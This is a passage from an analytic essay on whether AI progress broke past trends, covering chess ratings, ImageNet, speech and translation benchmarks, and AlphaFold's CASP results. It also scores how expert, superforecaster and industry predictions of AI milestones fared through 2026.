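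A forecast from 1957 isn't evidence of what specialists expected in 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, but IBM then heavily upgraded the machine, so an informed person could reasonably have bet on either side in the rematch. Without probabilities recorded beforehand, we can't say how surprising the result was. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, a score that an evenly matched player would equal or beat quite often, so the match isn't strong evidence that it was better than Kasparov.

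AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the Swedish list's top rating at the end of each year and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The list covers programs running on computers that people could buy, so it leaves out Deep Blue, which ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess. Deep Blue's win couldn't have shown up in the series, however big an advance it was. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs on ordinary computers became superhuman in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win, when the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov had 2851. That date is approximate because the programs earned their ratings against each other, not against people.

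The pace of progress in chess also looks steady over a longer period. One estimate puts a 1957 chess program at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, which implies a gain of 43 points a year up to 2006. Between 2006 and July 2020, the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. The 1957 estimate comes from a diagram with no stated source, so the close match between the two rates may be partly luck.

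AI Impacts found one notable irregularity, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. The association had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so the new program must have been a real advance. But the Swedish jump was roughly 120 points larger than theirs, and the average program on the Swedish list also gained 120 points that year. At around 50 points a year, 120 points is a little over two years of progress, so the new computers may account for about half of the jump.

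Learned programs changed the chess trend line less than one might expect from Go. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That 64 percent score implies an Elo lead of 100 points, or a little over two years of progress. Stockfish's supporters complained that DeepMind had used an outdated version with poor settings. If so, the real lead was smaller.

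AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's rating just under 3500, a figure it read off a small graph with unclear labels. The top program on the Swedish list was rated 3529 in 2019 and 3558 in July 2020. These ratings come from different pools of players, but they give no sign of a big jump. Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions in August 2020, so they don't show whether that changed the trend. Ratings are also harder to interpret at this level because the strongest programs draw most of their games against each other.

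The measured trend therefore held for chess, at least on ordinary computers. The best-known forecaster predicted a computer victory too early, unlike the Go experts who expected another decade of human wins.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

In the yearly ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs labeled photographs using a list of 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The lowest error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, lowered it to 16.4 percent.

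How far ahead of trend this was depends on the scale. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tried three:

| Scale | Change, 2010–11 | Change, 2011–12 | AlexNet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | down 2.4 points | down 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | error down 8.5% | error down 36% | 4 years |
| Photographs labeled per mistake | up 0.33 | up 2.2 | 6 years |

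On the first scale, for example, error fell 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at 2.4 points a year. AI Impacts preferred the other two scales, because cutting error from 50 percent to 49 is presumably easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. None of the three scales shows a jump of ten years.

All of these figures rest on a trend of two data points, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27.0 percent, 1.2 points higher than it was, the old rate of improvement would have been 1.2 points a year. AlexNet would then have been almost eight years ahead on the first scale, which is close to a moderate jump instead of a minor advance. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 24.6 percent, AlexNet would have been little more than one year ahead.

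AlexNet's score also has two versions. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses 15.3 percent, which the Toronto team reached by training on additional images. With that figure, the lead on the third scale is seven years instead of six.

The results after 2012 are more informative. The winners' errors were 11.7 percent in 2013, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 3.6 percent in 2015, when the winner beat the 5.1 percent error of the better of two people who took the test. The error fell by about 40 percent a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 8.5 percent in the only measurable year before AlexNet. AlexNet's own improvement of 36 percent was similar to those in the years that followed. On the logarithmic scale, the slope changed in 2012, and AlexNet was the first point on the steeper line. The earlier slope comes from a single interval, but it would have to be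 more than five times as steep to match the later one.

Nobody seems to have asked vision researchers beforehand what error they expected from the 2012 winner, so we can't measure their surprise in bits. A group at Berkeley wrote in 2014 that people at the contest's 2012 workshop had argued vigorously about what the result meant, especially about whether a network that could label photographs would also be good at locating objects in them. The group then showed that it was. Most entrants had switched to networks like AlexNet by the 2013 contest, so the result changed their minds about which method to use, but we can't infer from the switch how low an error they had thought possible.

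### Speech and translation

None of AI Impacts' 21 case studies is about speech recognition or translation, so neither field has a ready-made figure for how many years ahead of trend its advances were. Both fields have standard tests, and neural networks took over in both without a clear jump in the best scores.

Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, is a standard test of speech recognition. The word error rate counts the words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced the part of a conventional system that matches sounds to speech units with a deep network. When both versions were trained on the same 309 hours of recordings, the error rate fell from 23.6 to 16.1 percent. But a conventional system trained on about 2,000 hours already had an error rate of 17.1 percent.

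The network scored one point better than that system, but it made almost a third fewer errors than a system trained on equal data. This is a real example of a result that breaks the input-adjusted trend while hardly moving the plain one.

Error rates then kept falling, and Microsoft reported 5.9 percent in October 2016. That is about 18 percent fewer errors each year since 2011. People in the field often describe the 2000s as a plateau, and if they are right, speech recognition had a slope change much like ImageNet's. Their description alone isn't enough to establish this, so testing it would require a series of the best results on the same recordings from the decade before 2011, preferably with the amount of training data used for each.

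Translation researchers mostly use the BLEU score, which rates a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. On a widely used English–French test from 2014, the best system of the older, phrase-based type, which joined phrases from a large table, scored 37.0. A neural network from Google scored 34.8 that year, which beat an ordinary phrase-based system. Two years later, a combination of several Google networks passed the best phrase-based system with a score of 41.2.

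Research scores climbed over two years, but the change was much more abrupt for people who used Google Translate. In the autumn of 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based system with a neural one, and Google's human raters found about 60 percent fewer errors on average across several language pairs. The company had kept the old system in service while the new method was catching up in the laboratory, so several years of research reached the public at once.

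Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, who answered a few months before Google's switch, expected machines to outdo people at translating by 2024. But the question was about matching people, and nobody asked them what BLEU score to expect or when neural systems would take over, so Google's switch did not test their forecast. For speech, no comparable forecast from before 2011 is well known, so the evidence for any surprise is anecdotal.

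### Protein structure before DeepMind

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years, so they have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the order.

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein structure in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or are about to find, but haven't published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction. Nobody can tune a method to unpublished answers, so CASP is a far better source than anything available for Go.

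The usual score for a predicted protein structure is GDT_TS. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the real one and measures the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true position (an angstrom is a ten-millionth of a millimeter, a bit less than the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 50 percent are within 1 angstrom, 70 percent within 2, 85 percent within 4 and 95 percent within 8, the score is 75. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough guide in which a score around 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

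Progress at CASP was slow for most of the contest's history. An early assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, not a specialist source, lists the best median score as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, followed by stagnation. Lupas and colleagues, who assessed the 2020 contest, also describe a standstill from 2002 until 2016. According to Crow's *Go with the fold*, the community nearly abandoned the contest before David Baker's group made a large advance in 2014.

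The new idea was to use evolution to work out which parts of a protein are close together. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so a computer can look for such pairs by comparing related proteins from many species. From about 2010, better statistical methods made this reliable enough to be useful. Around 2016, Jinbo Xu's group showed that deep networks could do it better.

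### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind first entered the CASP protein-structure contest in 2018, with AlphaFold, and won. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds structure-predicting networks, had competed in the same contest with little success. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he found that AlphaFold's gain in the hardest category, proteins with no known relative to copy from, was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016.

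AlphaFold's jump was small when measured in years. It made 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one contest, which put it 0.8 of a contest, or about 1.6 years, ahead of the expected pace. The runner-up, a group led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the expected amount.

AlQuraishi attached a "mountainful of salt" to this estimate because it relied on only a few contests. Including the ten flat years before them would have lowered the old rate and made the jump bigger. The proteins also change from contest to contest. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that assessors divide proteins into units based partly on what the predictors got right, so the units may become larger and harder as the methods improve, which would hide some of the progress.

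AlQuraishi had another reason to think AlphaFold was only slightly early. Xu's method predicted distances between amino acids, which carry more information than a list of which ones touch, but it used a simple procedure to turn them into a shape. Zhang's method used a sophisticated procedure to build the shape but worked from the list. The two groups did not share their methods between contests. AlQuraishi thought that if they had combined their ideas, they might have matched AlphaFold, perhaps by the 2020 contest.

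People at the conference were more surprised than the size of the jump warranted. AlQuraishi noted that the advance from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large in points but had produced few headlines, if any. People asked him "What just happened?", and he described colleagues who first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them all, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then began to credit its success to money. They were shocked largely because a team of about ten people, most of them experts in machine learning, had beaten dozens of academic groups with decades of experience.

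He then forecast that if the trend continued with AlphaFold included, the average score on the hard proteins would reach about 85 in two more contests, by 2022, and people could call the problem solved for the overall fold. But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and he suspected that people had gone home a bit too optimistic.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all proteins in the 2020 contest and 87.0 on the hardest ones, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020). The median on the hardest proteins exceeded the level AlQuraishi had projected for 2022.

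AlQuraishi's reaction is unusually good evidence of surprise, because he described what he had expected at several times. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) wrote that in 2018 he had privately expected to wait until the late 2020s for scores above 90 on most proteins. Shortly before the conference, he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and guessed that its median score was about 80. Some days later he learned that the real median was about 12 points higher. He wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid".

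The late-2020s date comes from his memory, since he didn't include it in his 2018 post. But when people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he denied it, and hindsight bias would normally make a person more likely to believe they had predicted it.

Others in the field reacted similarly. Lupas and colleagues wrote that no one had been prepared. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* describes a contest of "baby steps" in which researchers had little reason to expect anything different in 2020. DeepMind's announcement quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, who said the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". His "would have" refers to a forecast that people might have given if asked.

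One group did answer a question in advance. From early 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave more than an 80 percent chance to a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. Had they spread that chance evenly over the twelve years, they would have given about 13 percent to the first two, and an arrival in 2020 would have been a surprise of about 3 bits. That is a serious miss but well short of a shock. (AlphaFold 2 didn't quite meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough, either.)

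AlQuraishi's forecast was also wrong mainly about one team. In 2018 he expected the median error in position to fall to 4 angstroms by 2022. AlphaFold 2 reduced it to 1.6 angstroms in 2020, but he judged that his forecast was about right for the next-best group.

### How large was the break?

The years-ahead figure for AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on the old trend, as it did for AlphaGo. By Lupas and colleagues' account, the best scores on hard proteins went from around 40 in 2016 to a little over 60 in 2018. Taking those as 40 and 60, and AlphaFold 2's 87 as the next point, gives these rough results:

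| Trend line | Points per year | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Latest step, 2016–18 | 10 | less than 1 year |
| AlQuraishi's projection (85 by 2022) | 6 | about 2 years |
| Whole period, 2002–18 | 1¼ | about 20 years |

The last line assumes that scores were already near 40 in 2002, as a standstill implies. It gives the only lead that AI Impacts would count as a substantial jump, but it is a poor trend line because progress had clearly sped up by 2016. The first line has the opposite problem, because it rests on a single step that the first AlphaFold helped to make so large. It therefore partly compares DeepMind's result with the company's own earlier work.

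The lead also depends on the scale, because GDT_TS can't go above 100 and points are presumably harder to gain near the top. The shortfall from 100 went from 60 to 40 to 13, and AlphaFold 2's lead becomes three and a half years if the shortfall is assumed to keep shrinking by the same proportion as in the step from 60 to 40. AlphaFold 2 cut the shortfall by about two thirds in two years, which is close to the reduction in ImageNet winners' error in the two years after AlexNet.

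AlQuraishi would object to that comparison. Some people called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein science, but he thought that description belonged to Xu's 2016 paper, the first to show that deep networks worked in the field. He considered AlexNet "incremental" compared with AlphaFold 2, which he likened to achieving the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012. He was looking at the gap between competitors in the same year, and he has a strong case on that measure. AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets in a contest where the top groups usually finish close together. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions were below 60. At the pace AlQuraishi projected, the other groups would have needed more than four years to catch up.

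A gap between competitors isn't quite a trend break, but it helps rule out some ordinary explanations for a jump in scores. If the 2020 proteins had been easy, every group would have done well, and by the organizers' own measure they were harder than those of the previous few contests. *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020) reported a significant improvement among the other groups, though most of the overall gain came from a single group.

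The assessors even considered whether the group had cheated. Before he knew whose predictions they were, one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory had experimental data on a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost ten years, so nobody could have copied the answer. The organizers added the protein to the contest, and the laboratory easily solved the structure with AlphaFold 2's prediction.

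More resources don't obviously explain the result. DeepMind trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equal to 100 to 200 graphics chips. It called this modest by the standards of large AI models, while AlQuraishi called it a lot by academic standards. The training data were about 170,000 publicly available structures, and AlQuraishi had pointed out in 2018 that new structures weren't appearing at an increasing rate. Predicting each protein's structure took 5 to 40 graphics chips running for hours or days, and he couldn't see why the method needed so much computing. Nobody has a series of scores and computing use for earlier entries, so there is no trend adjusted for inputs to compare the result with.

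Of the cases in this section, AlphaFold 2 comes closest to being both an expert surprise and a trend break. The surprise is well documented. AlphaFold 2 probably also departed from the earlier trend, but on the more reasonable trend lines the jump equaled two to four years of progress, not the decades Ramakrishnan's remark suggests.

### After the jump

It is impossible to tell from the same scores whether AlphaFold 2 also sped up later progress, because the scores had almost no room left to rise. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small gain on single proteins from 2020 to 2022 and almost none in 2024. They think predictions already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows.

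Forecasters adjusted quickly, and then went too far. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) opened in December 2021 and covered the 2022 contest. Its 127 forecasters gave an Alphabet win a 90 percent chance, but no Alphabet company won, a surprise of 3.3 bits. DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, hadn't entered. It had published its method in 2021, and many of the leading teams in 2022 built on it. No trend in accuracy could have warned forecasters that DeepMind would decide not to compete.

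Related problems had more room for improvement. AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that going from single proteins to complexes, in which several proteins fit together, would be easier than the step AlphaFold 2 had just made. Scores for complexes rose enormously between 2020 and 2022, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this directly to methods based on AlphaFold. The further gain by 2024 was smaller and may partly reflect easier targets. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures to learn from, deep learning was still no better than traditional methods in 2024, and both did very badly unless there was a similar structure to copy.

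## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

Hardly anyone put a probability on AlphaGo's win or AlphaFold 2's accuracy in advance. Since about 2016, though, people have made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show who was wrong, by how much and in which direction.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2016 and 2017

In April 2016 Miles Brundage plotted the best median Atari scores and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through them. In May he predicted a median of 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year. When he checked the following January, the medians in two new DeepMind papers were near the bottom and the top of that range. He hadn't forecast the mean score, which grew faster than even his exponential curve.

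He then published a list of forecasts for 2017, each with a probability, and graded them a year later with a Brier score, here the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Brundage got 0.22, "slightly better than chance but not great". (His sum includes one forecast that he had said he wouldn't count. Leaving it out gives 0.21.)

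The three Atari forecasts he read off a graph score 0.12, while the other eight score about 0.25, no better than tossing a coin. This fits his impression that his trend-based forecasts did best. But if he had excluded systems that used more computing power or data than earlier ones, the three would have scored 0.45.

All four of his wrong forecasts were too optimistic. For example, he expected speech recognition to beat the average person on most recognized tests, and a deep learning program to finish in the top three of a StarCraft contest (one came fourth). For the speech forecast, he relied on an expert who was optimistic about progress. Some of his forecasts could only be wrong by being too optimistic, because a forecast of "superhuman" play sets no upper limit that a program could exceed.

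Other early forecasters may also have expected AI to progress faster than it did. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this bias.

### Mathematics tests and the 2022 tournament

The first well-known miss in the other direction began in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, hired forecasters through the company Hypermind to predict benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best model at the time got about 7 percent right. The forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. Google published that result on the last day that counted, so the size of the miss was partly luck.

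According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins in Steinhardt's experiment. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

A larger test came from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts for predictions on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them were about AI, and these are the average probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

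| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, the surprise was 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. All four forecasts missed in the same direction, but the misses are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results.

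The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

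### A survey that mostly got 2025 right

People who expected AI to advance quickly did well on benchmarks in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for that year from 421 people, mostly readers it had reached through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
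|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%* | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%* | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
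| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

*After OpenAI announced its o3 model, these rose to 71.7 and 24 percent.

Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because some of them described the test as hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. They overestimated SWE-bench scores, in part because they expected scores to climb quickly to the top once they had started rising.

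Revenue came in at almost twice the median forecast, which Epoch AI found the most striking result. The forecasters' outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that the true annual rate for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters were extending growth of two or three times a year, and even tripling the true rate would have given only $19.2 billion.

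### LEAP and Todd's scores

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy institutes, as well as about 60 superforecasters. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, noted that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning of.

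Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast.

Oddly, Todd expected less by the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's median forecaster had expected a year earlier. Different starting points may explain part of this. The AI Digest's forecasters could see OpenAI's figure of 24 percent for o3, but the released version scored only about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

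On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert expected models to score 14 percent on the hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026. Models had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

LEAP also asked about the 80 percent time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This is the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update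 Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts by less. That ranking may change. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the public did. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

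In Todd's view, company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, was also fairly accurate. Overall, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

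Todd graded his own forecasts as well as other people's, and some of the figures he graded weren't formal forecasts. Of the forecasts he made for LEAP, he counts three where the result fell inside his interval and two where it was well above. His revenue forecast, a combined $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters did worst on original mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven unsolved problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical computer science colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved one. They were comfortable saying so because the prospect seemed so remote.

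In the 2020s, AI researchers still thought AI was decades away from solving a problem of this kind. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the median estimate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 27 years, or 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, surveying more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. The median was now about 2054, despite a year of rapid progress in AI.

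In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both problems are on the Clay list, so the 2024 survey's median was 28 years too late. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in September that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", in a statement published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

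LEAP's panelists were only slightly closer than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers 277 experts gave in August and September 2025. Their median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem was 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public answered similarly. Todd put the probability at 7 percent by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

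The panelists' written reasons are useful because they address whether success on existing tests carries over to a Millennium problem. Optimists pointed to the Olympiad medals and rising benchmark scores. One mathematician replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take an entire career. Many pessimists said that current AI couldn't produce the new concepts that a solution would need. Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

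Some of the low probabilities reflected the prize rules, though. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize, and many pessimists thought this ruled out the earlier dates whatever AI could do. Their low probabilities for an award by 2027 didn't necessarily mean they thought AI would fail to find a proof.

A few people in the industry had made forecasts that were nearly right. In January 2025, DeepMind's chief executive said that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI solved it about twenty months after his statement. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

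### Forecasts that came true late or not at all

Well-known people have also expected AI milestones far too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, perhaps ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code.

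AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked all four as misses in September. It had settled only five predictions by then, and the single hit was Olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. One hit in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such people are right, since the site picks the loudest predictions. Amodei's prediction may be late rather than wrong, depending on whose code one counts, because AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories by late 2026.

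All of these failed forecasts except Musk's were about what AI would do in workplaces, not how it would score on a test. A hospital can't replace a radiologist just because a program reads scans well. Someone has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, for example, and reading scans is only part of the job.

Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and so far it hasn't. In a March 2025 article, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was a fairly safe prediction, because one technology rarely changes national output or employment much in a year or two. But a forecaster who had inferred mass unemployment by 2026 from soaring test scores would have been badly wrong. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters slightly underestimated how much AI would help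 with work. They expected it to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

### Why Todd's forecasts were too slow

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his errors is that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last or progress would return to its old rate. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. A halfway forecast will miss whichever trend occurs, so an interval wide enough to include both would have expressed his doubt better.

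The time horizon question shows how much the choice mattered. In 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run, but closer to every four months in the recent data. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which matches the median expert's prediction. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. The panelists may not have done this calculation, but their answers are consistent with expecting the older rate to return.

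Todd's other reason was a mistake in reading graphs. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months reaches 32 percent after two years. Someone who saw the first step and expected another 2 points every six months would have predicted 10 percent, and would be surprised even though the trend hadn't changed.

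A score above 50 percent can't double, so near the top it makes more sense to track the share of problems that remain unsolved. On FrontierMath that share fell from 60 to 6 percent between the end of 2025 and September 2026, a tenfold drop in nine months. In percentage points, the same change is a gain of 54, which looks hardly more impressive than the earlier rise from almost nothing to 40.

Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

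### Would extrapolation have beaten the experts?

In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues noted that political experts in a long-running study had forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped AI experts could do better by using the regular trends in their own field.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where simple rules do well, so they don't show that extrapolation would have been more accurate on the four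 AI questions.

ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and people predict future events. In a LEAP survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that people who extended the trend lines had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

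In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts were frozen at one moment, while real superforecasters discuss questions in teams and keep updating their forecasts. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI forecasts as well as the best human teams, but the panelists had also been predicting the ForecastBench result.

A separate Metaculus contest also suggests that AI systems forecast nearly as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

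Extrapolating revenue at even the upper end of the usual growth rates gave far too low a figure for 2025. Extrapolation wouldn't have helped with the Millennium problems either, because there were no past AI solutions to extrapolate from. The only record was of human work, and many of LEAP's pessimists cited the fact that people had solved one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The experts' answers for 2027 and 2030 were 10 and 20 percent, almost exactly what they would have given if they had expected AI to make no difference before 2030.

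## Trend breaks in general AI systems

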